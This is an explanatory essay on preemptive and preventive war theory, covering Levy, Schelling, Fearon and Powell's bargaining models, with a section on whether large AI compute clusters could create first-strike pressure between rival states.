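# Visible military and compute buildup and the pressure to strike first

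## What are a preemptive strike, a preventive strike and a visible buildup?

States sometimes attack other states for reasons they regard as defensive. In June 1967 Israel attacked Egypt because its leaders expected Egypt and its allies to attack. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad, because its leaders feared that Iraq might later build an atomic bomb, though no Iraqi attack was in prospect. Strategists call the 1967 attack preemptive and the 1981 raid preventive. Israel could see the Egyptian troops in the Sinai desert and the reactor under construction, and it was reacting to them when it attacked. Scholars of war have long asked when the sight of a rival's preparations leads a state to attack. Some now ask the same about the very large data centres where companies develop artificial intelligence.

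### Preemption and prevention

In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Levy distinguishes preemptive from preventive strikes by motive. A state strikes preemptively when it believes that an attack on it is imminent and wants the advantage of moving first. It strikes preventively when it expects to lose power relative to a rival and would rather fight now than later fight on worse terms or bargain from a weaker position. Levy adds that leaders who preempt do not want a war but think they have no choice, whereas leaders who act preventively do want one in the short term. Leaders who want a preventive war need not fire the first shot. On Levy's account, German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first.

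RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, points out that a distant threat of attack gives a state little reason to preempt, since it can still do so later if matters do not improve. A state considering a preventive strike because it fears its own decline has more reason to act early, since it expects its position to worsen while it waits.

Definitions differ on borderline cases. The US Defense Department's definition of a preemptive attack required "incontrovertible evidence" that an enemy attack was imminent. RAND's researchers thought this too narrow for analysis, because a government that strikes when it thinks an attack is likely, though not certain, has the same motive. They placed preemption and prevention at the two ends of a continuum and called the whole range "anticipatory attack". Levy limits prevention to military responses to an adverse shift in relative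 military power, leaving out wars over lost prestige or a decaying international order, which some other scholars include. He also leaves out covert action, which he lists among the alternatives to preventive war. That exclusion matters for AI because a government might well try cyber sabotage before bombing. Such sabotage would not be preventive war in Levy's sense, but it would still be a preventive strike in the ordinary sense of an attack made to keep a rival from growing stronger.

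Real decisions mix motives. Levy knows of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient, and so prefers to speak of a preventive motivation rather than of preventive wars as a type. The strategist Gray (2007), in *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, finds it hard to name a war in which prevention played no part. If both are right, labelling a case explains little, and it is more useful to judge how much each motive mattered.

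### Why officials prefer the word "preemptive"

Gray calls preemption uncontroversial and prevention controversial, and officials have an obvious interest in calling their strikes preemptive. Prevention is more controversial partly for legal reasons. After British forces destroyed the American steamer *Caroline* in 1837, Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote to the British minister in Washington that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers still use this passage, reprinted in *A Return to the Caroline Correspondence, 1838–1842* (2017), as a test of imminence. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" and does not mention attacks that a state merely expects. According to RAND's summary of the law, lawyers who accept self-defence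 against an expected attack have traditionally held that the state striking first must know with near certainty that the attack is imminent.

Preventive strikes fail that test almost by definition. Some legal scholars have therefore proposed loosening it, for instance by allowing a state to act when it is about to lose its last chance to stop a threat, as Israel claimed to be in 1981. The test would then depend on how long the defender can wait rather than on how soon the enemy will attack. RAND found in 2006 that no such proposal had won wide acceptance. Gray, by contrast, considers preventive action "legal, or legal enough", but he concedes that on his reading the law does not constrain a state's decision to use force at all, which gives others a good reason to resist that reading.

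Most Americans also favoured imminence as a condition for attack, but they were more divided when asked about particular weapons. *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* (2005) reports a November 2003 survey in which 76 per cent agreed that the United States should not attack states that pose no imminent threat. When the question mentioned chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, 50 per cent supported force and 43 per cent opposed it. The split was 47 to 43 for an Iran suspected of developing nuclear weapons.

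In *Law and Public Intuition on the Use of Force, Part 2*, Anderson and Reiss (2018) gave generic scenarios to about 1,000 American internet users. Few thought a strike was justified when a foreign country had merely improved its ability to attack, and support for conventional force hardly changed when the threat was nuclear. These results don't necessarily conflict with the 2003 findings, because Anderson and Reiss asked about countries that already had nuclear weapons. They deliberately left out attacks meant to stop a country from getting them, the issue that had divided respondents in 2003. Most likely, people want a threat to be imminent when they think in general terms, but many drop that condition when someone names a frightening weapon that does not yet exist.

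Governments have blurred the distinction between preemption and prevention. The 2002 US National Security Strategy applied "preemption" to threats that had not fully formed, and RAND classes the 2003 invasion of Iraq as preventive. Israel called its opening attack on Iran on 28 February 2026 "preemptive". Two days later, US secretary of state Marco Rubio said that the United States had also faced an imminent threat. He said Washington knew Israel was going to attack, expected Iran to respond by hitting American forces, and struck before it could. *Rubio claims US acted over 'imminent threat' from Iran missile plans* (News, 2026) also cites media reports that Pentagon officials had told congressional staff there was no intelligence that Iran planned to attack US forces first.

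Rubio's argument has the form of preemption because it rests on an imminent attack, although that attack would have been retaliation for one by America's own ally. He also reasoned preventively when he said that the aim was to destroy Iran's missile and naval capabilities and that the operation "needed to happen" whatever had triggered its timing (Gulf News, *Rubio says Israel's strike plan triggered US attack on Iran*). The White House combined the two ideas in the phrase "imminent nuclear threat", which appears in JNS's *Rubio* alongside a denial by Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, that he had seen evidence that Iran was about to strike first. *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (Finucane, 2026), by a former State Department lawyer, argues that the American letter to the Security Council failed to identify a legal basis for the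 attack. An official's choice of word is therefore poor evidence of motive, much weaker than evidence of what the government expected its enemy to do and how soon.

### Three kinds of buildup

"Buildup" is a loose word too, and people use it for activities that run on very different clocks.

Mobilisation prepares a state's existing forces to fight, and takes days or weeks. The state calls up reservists, moves units towards a border, fuels aircraft and stocks depots. This is the kind of buildup most closely tied to preemption, because an army must usually do these things before it attacks, although an army that fears attack must do them too. RAND notes that a state may also feel it has to strike before its enemy finishes mobilising or dispersing its forces, because a first strike after that would achieve little.

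An arms programme, in which a state designs and buys ships, missiles or warheads or reforms its army, takes years. A half-built warship can't be used in an attack, so a rival normally worries about the threat the programme will pose later. Before 1914, German leaders looked ahead to 1917, when they expected Russia to complete its army reforms and modernise its railways. Levy observes that even a limited gain can provoke an attack if it takes the state making it past an important threshold, and that the clearest such threshold is acquiring a nuclear weapon.

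Industrial capacity is the slowest and most ambiguous of the three. Steelworks, oil refineries, shipyards and laboratories serve civilian customers and may never serve an army, but they limit what an army could one day have. Levy's earlier article, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, describes leaders who see their state's military power "and potential" declining, and industry supplies that potential. On Levy's reading, Japan's leaders in 1941 worried most about their shortage of resources and their inability to keep pace with American economic power.

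Industrial projects can also add to military strength. The trans-Siberian railway carried passengers and freight, but Japan saw that its completion would let Russia project far more force into East Asia, and this concern contributed to the Japanese decision for war in 1904. Levy treats the railway as a sudden increase in military strength that the usual statistics on armies, economies and populations do not capture. He leaves open which kinds of growth frighten rivals most, and notes that formal models of power shifts treat power as a single quantity. Evidence from arms programmes therefore does not automatically apply to factories or data centres.

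### Where AI clusters belong

*Compute* is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. It comes mainly from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres, large buildings with heavy-duty power and cooling. An *AI cluster* is a set of these chips linked so closely that they work as one machine, in one data centre or several.

Companies use clusters to train models and to run them. During *training*, the chips process enormous quantities of text, images or practice problems and gradually adjust the numbers that determine how the model responds. For the largest models, this occupies a great many chips for weeks or months. *Running* a model means using it once it is trained, whether to answer a question, write a program or control other software. A single copy needs far fewer chips than training did, but a company that serves millions of customers or runs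 many copies at once can fill whole data centres. Much of the hardware can do both.

Training a model produces numbers called *model weights*. Anyone who has the weights, suitable chips and the accompanying software can run the model. The weights are stored as a file, which people can copy, move or steal like any other. Unlike a reactor or a battleship, a trained model can therefore be in more than one place at once.

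An AI cluster appears to be industrial capacity. Private companies build most of the large ones, mainly for commercial customers, and a cluster cannot invade a country by itself. To turn AI into military strength, a country also needs weapons or cyber tools that use it, officers who trust it, and matching supplies and training. Someone who expects AI to spread through the economy as electricity did will class clusters as industrial capacity and expect rivals to respond as they usually do to industrial growth, by building their own.

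Others would group clusters with arms programmes because they forecast that one training run could produce *superintelligence*, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and that its owner could quickly use it to create new weapons or launch crippling cyberattacks. If so, a cluster would be more like a plant for making bomb fuel than a steelworks, and a rival would fear the date when the cluster's owner crossed that threshold. The same forecast is often made about *AGI* (artificial general intelligence), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, although definitions differ.

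Some clusters could arguably even be likened to mobilised forces. A model that can already break into computer networks doesn't need to be moved into position, and its owner could switch chips from commercial work to an attack without any movement that a satellite would show. But this argument applies to running a capable model, not to constructing the building or training a model inside it, so a cluster's age and size are weak evidence of whether the comparison fits. These disagreements are about what AI will be able to do and how fast, which no definition will settle. Treating clusters as industrial capacity is the sensible starting point because it requires the fewest assumptions.

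### What a rival has to judge

Three questions bear on whether any buildup creates pressure to strike first. One is whether it makes an attack look imminent, which is the question behind preemption. Observation alone is seldom enough to answer it. RAND's researchers stress that people can infer little about intentions from objects and actions that are easy to see; conspicuous preparations may be a feint, a defensive measure or the prelude to an attack.

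A rival must also judge how large and how lasting a shift in power the buildup will bring. A state that expects to recover its position has less reason to gamble on war. Levy thinks the speed of the shift may matter too. A fast shift leaves less time to find allies, rearm or reach a settlement, and leaders who are unsure how far the other state will rise may take the speed as a sign of its final lead. Expectations about intent also matter, because a stronger neighbour is a threat chiefly if it is likely to use its strength.

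Finally, it matters whether the buildup puts something valuable where an attacker can hit it. A state may be alarmed and still have nothing useful to bomb. RAND defines *first-strike advantage* as the gain from attacking rather than letting the enemy attack at a time of its choosing. Israel's advantage in 1967 was very large because a surprise raid could wreck the Arab air forces. For a preventive strike, much depends on how long the damage lasts. Levy writes that if the target state can rebuild within a few years, the benefit may be too brief to justify the risk. This benefit is hard to assess for an AI cluster, because the building can't be moved and the chips are expensive to replace, but a copy of the model's weights may already be somewhere else.

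## When does fear of being attacked lead a state to attack first?

### Reciprocal fear

The economist Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, used a burglary to introduce what he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or expects him to shoot, and either belief gives him a reason to fire first. Schelling had the United States and the Soviet Union in mind.

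Each side prefers peace to winning a war by surprise, so neither has a reason to attack a rival it trusts. But if there is going to be a war, each would rather start it, so each has a reason to attack if it expects the other to. Each also knows this about the other. A government that does not want war may then attack because it thinks its rival mistakenly expects an attack and is about to strike. Intuitively, these fears should compound, so that a small initial chance of attack grows as each side allows for the other's fear.

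Schelling asked whether this could happen between rational opponents who understood their predicament, and first answered that it could not. In his model, each side values no war at 1 and a war that both start at once at 0. A side that surprises the other gets *h*, and the other gets −*h*. Both sides also know the probability *P* that the rival will attack when it should not, through irrationality or by mistake. Waiting brings 1 if the rival stays peaceful and −*h* if it attacks, which averages (1 − *P*) − *Ph*. Attacking brings *h* if the rival would have stayed peaceful and 0 if it attacks too, which averages (1 − *P*)*h*. Waiting is better as long as *P* is below 1 − *h*.

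If *h* is 0.5, the limit is a 50 per cent chance of attacking irrationally. When each side has a 20 per cent chance, both still choose peace, and because each can work out that the other will, neither fears an attack beyond that original 20 per cent. At 80 per cent, both attack. If only one side is over the limit, its rival attacks in self-defence, and it attacks in anticipation. Fear of the other's fear adds nothing to this calculation, since the danger either stays at its original level or becomes certain war. The limit falls as surprise becomes more valuable. When *h* is 0.9, a 10 per cent chance is enough to make both sides attack.

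Schelling found a gradual spiral when he let fear change how likely people were to shoot, instead of only which choice they made. A nervous householder is more likely to fire, the burglar sees this and becomes nervous too, and his nervousness frightens the householder further. A cabinet that votes can behave the same way even if each minister is rational, because a more alarming estimate of the danger persuades more ministers to vote for an attack.

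Fear of being attacked can lead a single rational leader to attack first when the warning system is fallible. Operators can miss an attacking plane or mistake a seagull for one, and with given equipment they can reduce missed attacks only by accepting more false alarms. When an attack seems more likely, a sensible government tells operators to require less evidence before raising an alarm. This raises the risk that it will respond to a false alarm by attacking first, believing it is retaliating, which gives its rival reason to require less evidence too.

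Suppose each side's chance of attacking is 2 per cent plus half the other side's chance. The two chances push each other up and settle at 4 per cent. If the fraction is nine-tenths instead of half, they settle at 20 per cent, and if it is one or more, they keep rising until war is certain. Schelling's equations also allow both stable and explosive outcomes.

Not everyone accepts that rational states could fall into this trap. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) cites Robert Powell's argument that no such dynamic exists between rational adversaries. Fearon finds it far-fetched that two states would fail to coordinate on peace if each wanted to attack only when it expected the other to, since they could simply talk. This is a good reply to the burglar story but a weaker one to the problem of false alarms, because talks between leaders don't help an operator interpret what is on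 the screen. Schelling also noted that an agreement to make warning systems less prone to false alarms would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can't see how long a government will wait to be sure, even if they can examine its radar sets.

### Offence, defence and the security dilemma

Political scientists call a related problem the *security dilemma*. No higher authority can enforce promises between states, so one state's efforts to make itself safer can make another less safe, whatever the first intended. For example, a state that seeks control of the land along its border as a buffer may alarm others with interests there.

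The political scientist Robert Jervis, who helped develop the idea of the security dilemma, argued that it is worse when offence has the advantage over defence. Even a state that only wants to be left alone then has reason to acquire forces that could attack, and its neighbours have to worry about being hit first. If defence has the advantage, a state can protect itself with fortifications that threaten nobody. The dilemma is also worse when defensive preparations look the same as offensive ones.

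Fearon agrees that the security dilemma may drive arms races and competition for territory, but he denies that it is enough to explain war. War destroys things that both sides value. If both can foresee this, they should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting, so a theory of war has to explain what stops them.

### The first-strike condition

In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) considers two states, A and B, dividing a territory worth 1. Suppose each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, and war would cost each of them 0.15 of the territory's value. A can expect 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 from fighting, so it will accept any larger share in peace. The same is true of B, so B will let A have up to 0.65. Both states therefore prefer any division that gives A between 0.35 and 0.65 to war. These divisions make up the *bargaining range*, and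 its width equals the sum of the two sides' costs.

Fearon showed that two states have no peaceful settlement both will keep when the advantage of striking first exceeds their combined costs of war. Let *f* be A's chance of winning if A strikes first, *s* its chance if B does, and *a* and *b* the costs of war to A and B. A can attack whenever it likes, so it will keep the peace only if its share of what is in dispute is at least *f* − *a*. B can also attack whenever it likes, and its chance of winning would then be 1 − *s*, so it will keep the peace only if its own share is at least 1 − *s* − *b*. That leaves A with at most *s* + *b*. Peaceful settlements therefore lie between *f* − *a* and *s* + *b*, and there are none when the first-strike advantage, *f* − *s*, is greater than *a* + *b*.

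| A's chance if it strikes first (*f*) | A's chance if B strikes first (*s*) | First-strike advantage (*f* − *s*) | Shares for A that keep the peace, with costs of 0.15 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | none |

In the last row, A will accept no less than 0.55, and B will concede no more than 0.45. An equal split would give each state 0.5, which is better than the 0.35 each could expect from an evenly matched war that both started at once. But either could get 0.55 by striking first, and no one can enforce a promise not to. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Even the prospect of many future dealings doesn't help, because a state that is attacked first may not survive to retaliate.

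Fearon distinguishes several meanings of "offensive advantage," only one of which creates this trap. If attackers lose fewer lives and resources than defenders but are no more likely to win, the bargaining range narrows but the trap does not arise. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely, leaders who care most about survival may find war less attractive, which can widen the range.

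He also doubts that first-strike advantages often eliminate the range. He thinks it more plausible that smaller advantages narrow it and so make other causes of war more dangerous. In the second row of the table, A insists on at least 0.45. If B thinks A's chance of winning is 0.1 lower than A does, B will concede no more than 0.45, and any further disagreement leaves no deal that both would accept. With no first-strike advantage, their estimates would have to differ by more than 0.3 to rule out a deal. A narrow range also makes it harder to settle disputes over things that are awkward to divide, and it leaves less room for posturing. Fearon suggests that relatively few costly signals of resolve were enough to commit both sides to war in 1914 because leaders believed in large first-strike advantages.

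### How visible mobilisation enters

When one state sees another mobilising, it may raise its estimate of the chance that the rival will attack, which is Schelling's *P*. It may also see that its chance of winning is better now than it will be once the rival is ready. Suppose it would have a 0.6 chance of winning if it struck while the rival's reservists were still travelling, and a 0.4 chance if it waited for a fully mobilised rival to attack. With these figures, which are in the second row of the table, two states that were evenly matched a week earlier now have a third of their former bargaining range. Unlike the preventive motive, this pressure lasts only while the rival is unready.

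The mobilising state may also feel pressure to attack first, because its rival can now see what it is doing. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) studied when a government should use a means of surprise such as a double agent, a cracked code or a new weapon. Using it will probably reveal it, which is a reason to save it for an important occasion, but waiting also has drawbacks. In Axelrod's illustrative dice game, the best policy is to wait for a three or better, which is worth $8.25 on average, while a player who holds out for a six can expect to lose $3.

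*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) later adapted the model to secret ways of breaking into computer systems. Each such resource has a *stealth*, the chance that it will still work next time if its owner uses it now, and a *persistence*, the chance that it will still work if its owner does not. In the paper's main example, the stakes vary at random from 1 to 6 and stealth is half of persistence. The owner should then use a resource with 10 per cent persistence at once, however low the stakes, but keep one with 100 per cent persistence until the stakes reach 4.

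Surprise is an asset of this kind for an army preparing to attack, although neither model is about mobilisation. Surprise has low persistence once the rival has seen the troop trains, because the rival may scatter its aircraft and call up its reserves within days. A government that has decided on war, or nearly decided, then has reason to attack before its own preparations are complete.

The analogy has limits. Axelrod assumes that the decision to use the resource does not affect the stakes, but starting a war plainly does. A state that mobilised purely for defence also has no surprise attack to save. Losing surprise can also make an attack less attractive, because *f* falls if the rival is already alert, and the bargaining range widens again. The pressure to attack early should be greatest when a government still has most of its surprise and expects to lose it soon.

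The value of surprise also makes it harder to negotiate. Before the war of 1904, Japan's leaders knew more about their army's strength than Russia's leaders did, and on Fearon's account Russia refused to compromise largely because it did not believe Japan would dare attack. Japan could not correct this mistake by explaining how it planned to win, since that might have spoiled the plan. Japan's chief of staff put the odds of winning at even if the attack began immediately.

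States have an incentive to save surprises for the occasions that matter most. Axelrod concludes that leaders may therefore become overconfident in predicting their opponents just when the stakes grow large, and that better means of observation may even increase the potential for surprise.

### Vulnerable and survivable forces

A first-strike advantage depends heavily on how much the first strike can destroy. Suppose a state parks a hundred aircraft in groups of ten. Ten raiders could destroy them all if each hit one group. If the same aircraft were in separate shelters and each raider could destroy only one, ninety would survive to hit back. Concentrated, exposed forces raise the attacker's chance of winning and lower their owner's chance if it waits, which gives the owner a reason to strike before it loses them. When both sides have such forces, the gap between *f* and *s* can be very wide.

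If most of a state's missiles or aircraft would still be usable after a surprise attack, its rival gains little by striking first, and the state can wait to see whether a warning is false. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after being hit *second-strike capability*. In his magazine article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling argued that a force able to survive an attack would help against "accidental," "preemptive" and "false alarm" attacks alike.

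Schelling warned that this reasoning might lead someone worried about surprise attack to favor more missiles rather than fewer, contrary to the usual view of disarmament. Suppose that a state needs 50 surviving missiles to retaliate, and that each incoming missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the state has 100 missiles, an enemy can cut them to about 50 by firing 100 of its own. If the state has 200, the enemy must fire two at each, or 400 in all, to get the same result. Two rivals with 200 missiles each would therefore be safer from surprise attack than two with 100 each.

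Schelling also concluded that a state may benefit from visibly weakening its own ability to attack by surprise, or from paying to improve its rival's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful partners who each put a padlock on the vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

### When more weapons help

More weapons do not always make a state more secure, even when the weapons can survive an attack. *Conflict and deterrence under strategic risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2010) compares two situations in which fear is a motive for conflict. When both sides have complete information, more weapons always make peace easier to maintain. Under what the paper calls strategic risk, the two sides have different information about their circumstances, so neither can be sure how the other sees them. Adding weapons then helps peace at some levels of armament and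 harms it at others.

The difference comes from the model's two motives for attacking. A predatory attacker wants to profit from a rival that would otherwise stay peaceful, while a preemptive attacker fears that the rival is about to strike. Greater destructive power on both sides makes predation less attractive, but it also makes being caught unprepared worse. Only the first effect matters if each side is confident that the other will stay peaceful, but if either has doubts, the second may outweigh it.

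Chassang and Padró i Miquel also find that under strategic risk an imbalance of military strength can make peace easier. One possible reason is that a much stronger state has less to fear from a surprise attack, so its weaker neighbour has less reason to expect it to strike first out of fear. This challenges the common view that parity is safest, although the result shows only that imbalance *can* help.

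*The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) offers another model of when to expect reciprocal fear. In this model, aggression by one side makes aggression by the other more attractive only when conflict does little damage and the first mover has a large advantage. Otherwise, the more aggressive each side expects the other to be, the more reason it has to back down, and wars result from failures of deterrence. If the model is right, the burglar story is a poor guide to most rivalries, including those in which war would be ruinous for everyone.

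### The costs of war

The main objection to this argument is that the costs of war are usually larger than any advantage from striking first. If war costs each side 0.15 of what they are fighting over, moving first would have to raise a state's chance of winning by more than 0.3, for example from 0.33 to 0.67, to eliminate the bargaining range. If war costs each side more than half of what they are fighting over, no first-strike advantage can eliminate the range, because *f* − *s* cannot be greater than 1. Fearon adds that even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, they did not reason that war was inevitable whatever diplomats agreed. They had lived at peace with the same military technology until that summer. Concern about striking first arose late in the crisis, and leaders weighed it against the political disadvantages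 of doing so. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a set of teaching notes, likewise argues that first-strike advantages rarely outweigh the costs of war, so preemptive wars should be infrequent.

The objection is convincing against the claim that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves, but much weaker against Fearon's more modest claim that they narrow the range and leave less room for error. The formula measures costs as shares of the prize, so a government that believes its survival is at stake will count the same destruction as a smaller cost than it would in a quarrel over a border province. Governments also act on their beliefs about *f* and *s*, which may be wrong. Fearon is right that Europe had long been at peace with the weapons of 1914, but first-strike advantages also depend on the readiness and position of forces, which mobilisation can change within days.

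## When does a rival's growing strength make war now look better than war later?

Mobilisation creates pressure to attack that lasts days or weeks, but a rival's long-term growth can create pressure that lasts years. Fearon thinks preventive motives have been more common and more important in practice than preemptive ones. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who argued that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

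Decline alone doesn't explain why a state starts a war. While the rising state is still relatively weak, it has good reason to offer its rival concessions, so a theory of preventive war also has to explain why the two cannot agree on terms.

### The commitment problem

The rising state would gladly promise restraint to avoid being attacked while it is weak, and its rival would prefer a reliable promise to a war. But as Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both know that the promise would be worthless once the rising state was dominant. No world government can enforce it. Slantchev stresses that the rising state may sincerely want to bind itself. Once it is stronger, though, it will have no reason to accept the old terms.

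Before 1914, for example, German and Austrian leaders feared what Russia would do in the Balkans as its army grew. Russia could have tried to head off an attack by promising not to press Austria-Hungary too hard there. Fearon thinks such a deal was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, Austria-Hungary would have had to tolerate a more aggressive Russian policy, which would have tempted Russia to pursue one even if it did not want to conquer anybody.

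On this account, a declining state attacks because it fears having to accept a worse peace later. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, the United States did not expect Iraq to invade it. In Fearon's reading, the United States fought to stop Iraq from gaining enough control over oil to have leverage over countries that depended on that oil. Slantchev concludes that assuring a declining state that its rival will never attack is irrelevant.

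Levy also counts fear of a later war as a preventive motive, and expects it to be stronger when leaders think that war is more likely. Some leaders have reasoned this way. Levy quotes Moltke, the German chief of staff, who said in 1912 that he believed war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better".

The declining state has a commitment problem too. If it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms, its rival could not use its new strength to win concessions, and the declining state would have no need to attack now. But both sides know that when the time comes, the declining state will lose less by giving way than by fighting.

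Better information does not solve this problem. Russia and Japan disagreed about their relative strength in 1904, but two states can also fight when they agree exactly on who is rising and by how much. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain grew more willing to fight in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. Days before the war, the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really meant to annex land in the east.

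### A two-period illustration

The following illustration simplifies the models of Fearon and Powell and uses invented numbers. Two states dispute something worth 1 this year and *W* over all later years. The declining state would win a war with probability *p* this year, but only *p* − *d* in any later year. The winner of a war takes everything from then on. War costs the declining state *c* whenever it happens.

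The rising state can give up all of this year's stake to avoid a war, but it can offer nothing more because its rival won't believe promises about later years. Next year the rising state will concede just enough to make its rival prefer peace to war. Both states know all these numbers, and both judge a gamble by its average result.

War now is worth *p*(1 + *W*) − *c* to the declining state. Peace is worth at most 1 this year plus (*p* − *d*)*W* − *c* in later years. Its rival will leave it no more than that later amount, which is what it could get by fighting next year. War now is therefore better when *Wd* is greater than 1 − *p*. Here *Wd* is what the declining state loses in later years by letting the shift happen, and 1 − *p* is how much more it gets this year from its rival's best offer than it would expect to win by fighting.

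Suppose that *W* is 5, as if there were five more years each worth the same as this one, and *p* is 0.7. War now is worth 0.7 × 6, or 4.2, less its cost. If the declining state's chance of winning will fall by 0.10, peace is worth 1 + 0.6 × 5, or 4.0, less the same cost, so the state attacks. If its chance will fall by only 0.05, peace is worth 4.25 less that cost, so it does not attack. The threshold is a fall of 0.06, which changes with *W* and *p*.

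| Chance of winning now (*p*) | Value of later years (*W*) | Shift above which war pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 0.015 |

The second row shows why a state that is already weak has less reason to attack. It would probably lose a war, so a generous offer this year makes up for more of its future losses. Levy finds that weaker states rarely fight preventively, although he counts Japan in 1941 as an important exception.

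### What happens to the cost of war

The cost of war cancels out because the declining state loses the same amount whether it fights now or waits. If it fights now, it bears the cost directly. If it waits, its rival exploits its wish to avoid that cost by offering terms that are worse by the same amount. In Fearon's version, which also discounts the future, the two amounts differ slightly, so a small part of the cost remains.

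The costs cancel only while the declining state still has something to lose next year. In the example with a shift of 0.10, it could expect to win 3 by fighting next year, before subtracting the cost of war. If that cost is more than 3, its rival can take everything next year, so peace is worth only the 1 it gets this year. Fighting now is worth less than peace once war costs more than 3.2, a little over half of everything at stake. So the prospect of a ruinous war can still deter a state that faces a steep decline.

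The result also depends on who gains from keeping the peace next year. The illustration above gives the whole gain to the rising state. Slantchev considers the opposite case, in which the rising state makes the most generous offer it could credibly make next year, giving its rival everything both sides save by not fighting. In his example, the two periods are worth the same and the declining state's chance of winning falls from three-quarters to one-third. Even a shift this large brings war only if the two sides' combined costs are less than a sixth of one period's stake. With the same offer in the illustration, combined costs of 0.3 would raise the dividing line from 0.06 to 0.12, so the shift of 0.10 would not lead to war.

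Powell also assumes that war destroys part of the prize and that the declining state makes the offers. Patient states then fight only over a shift of more than about 0.18 if war would destroy 15 per cent of the prize, or about 0.43 if it would destroy 30 per cent. Real bargaining probably falls between these versions and the illustration. The condition that *Wd* exceeds 1 − *p* is therefore best read as a minimum requirement for preventive war, and many shifts that meet it will not lead to war.

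Powell finds, more generally, that bargaining fails when power shifts from one round to the next by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. He shows that the first-strike problem is a special case. A state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power against itself.

### Large, fast, lasting and avoidable by force

The size of the shift in power matters most directly. Levy expects war to be more likely when the rising state will overtake its rival than when it will only narrow the gap, unless the gain crosses a threshold such as acquiring nuclear weapons. How large a shift advanced AI could bring is much disputed.

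Speed matters because a slow shift gives the two states time to adjust their terms. In the illustration, war follows if the chance of winning falls by 0.10 in one step. But if it falls by 0.05 next year and another 0.05 the year after, and the states strike a new bargain each year, neither fall is large enough to cause war. According to Slantchev, this is why scholars usually say that shifts must be rapid as well as large.

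Krainin (2015) shows that a relatively slow shift can also cause war if it persists, sometimes after a delay. The last row of the table suggests why, since a fall of only 0.02 a year is enough when later years are worth 20 times as much as this one. Whether a shift counts as fast therefore depends on how far ahead a government looks.

The choice also depends on how long a state expects the shift to last. Levy reports that Britain in the mid-1930s expected Germany's advantage to be temporary, and he calls this expectation the critical reason for its policy of appeasement.

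Finally, force must be able to stop the shift. Defeating an army does not stop a population from growing or an economy from recovering, and Levy notes that the true sources of a future threat are often economic. The illustration leaves out this problem because a declining state that wins keeps the whole prize for good. A preventive attack makes most sense when the rival's growth depends on a few things that an attacker can destroy or seize.

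### Allies, arms and short horizons

*Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) notes that power shifts have only sometimes led to war. The United States overtook Britain peacefully in the late nineteenth century, and it did not attack the Soviet Union or China to stop them from acquiring nuclear weapons. Instead of attacking, a declining state can look for allies, build up its own forces or try to revive its economy. Levy argues that allies are easier to find when there are several great powers. Preventive war is also riskier in that situation, because it may leave the winner too weak to face another great power.

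These alternatives have drawbacks. Levy's working hypothesis is that great powers are reluctant to rely on others for long-term security, because alliances tend not to last, and economic revival may come too late if the danger is close. States also have to pay for arms every year, and Powell points out that a state may prefer to fight if deterring its rival indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat.

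Domestic politics can also restrain a declining state. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* claims that no democracy has ever started a preventive war. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is a counterexample if RAND is right to class it as preventive. Levy considers the claim too strong but finds it plausible that democracies are more constrained. Elected leaders answer for a war they start but can leave the consequences of decline to their successors. A leader who counts only the next two years has a *W* of 2 and would need a shift of more than 0.15.

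But Levy cites psychological research suggesting that people take greater risks to avoid losses than to make gains. Leaders who see only bad options may therefore gamble on a war that the calculation does not support.

### Bargaining over the source of the shift

A rising state can also give up some of its future strength. Fearon says this may be in its interest if doing so prevents an attack. He sees the old European practice of "compensation" as an example, in which a state that gained territory was supposed to let others make matching gains. In the illustration, the rising state would only need to cut the shift from 0.10 to just under 0.06.

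In Chadefaux's model (*Bargaining over power*, 2011), both states are fully informed, and shifts in power never lead to war if the states can negotiate over what determines their power. His examples of such bargains are demilitarised zones and arms programmes that states abandon to avoid a preventive attack.

A deal that removes the rising state's future advantage is the strongest of the replies, because it does not depend on a promise not to use that advantage. But the deal has to be hard to reverse. If the rising state can secretly resume an arms programme, its promise not to do so is no more credible than a promise of restraint. Monteiro argues in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that most large and rapid shifts come from decisions to arm, which makes a rival's uncertainty about those decisions important.

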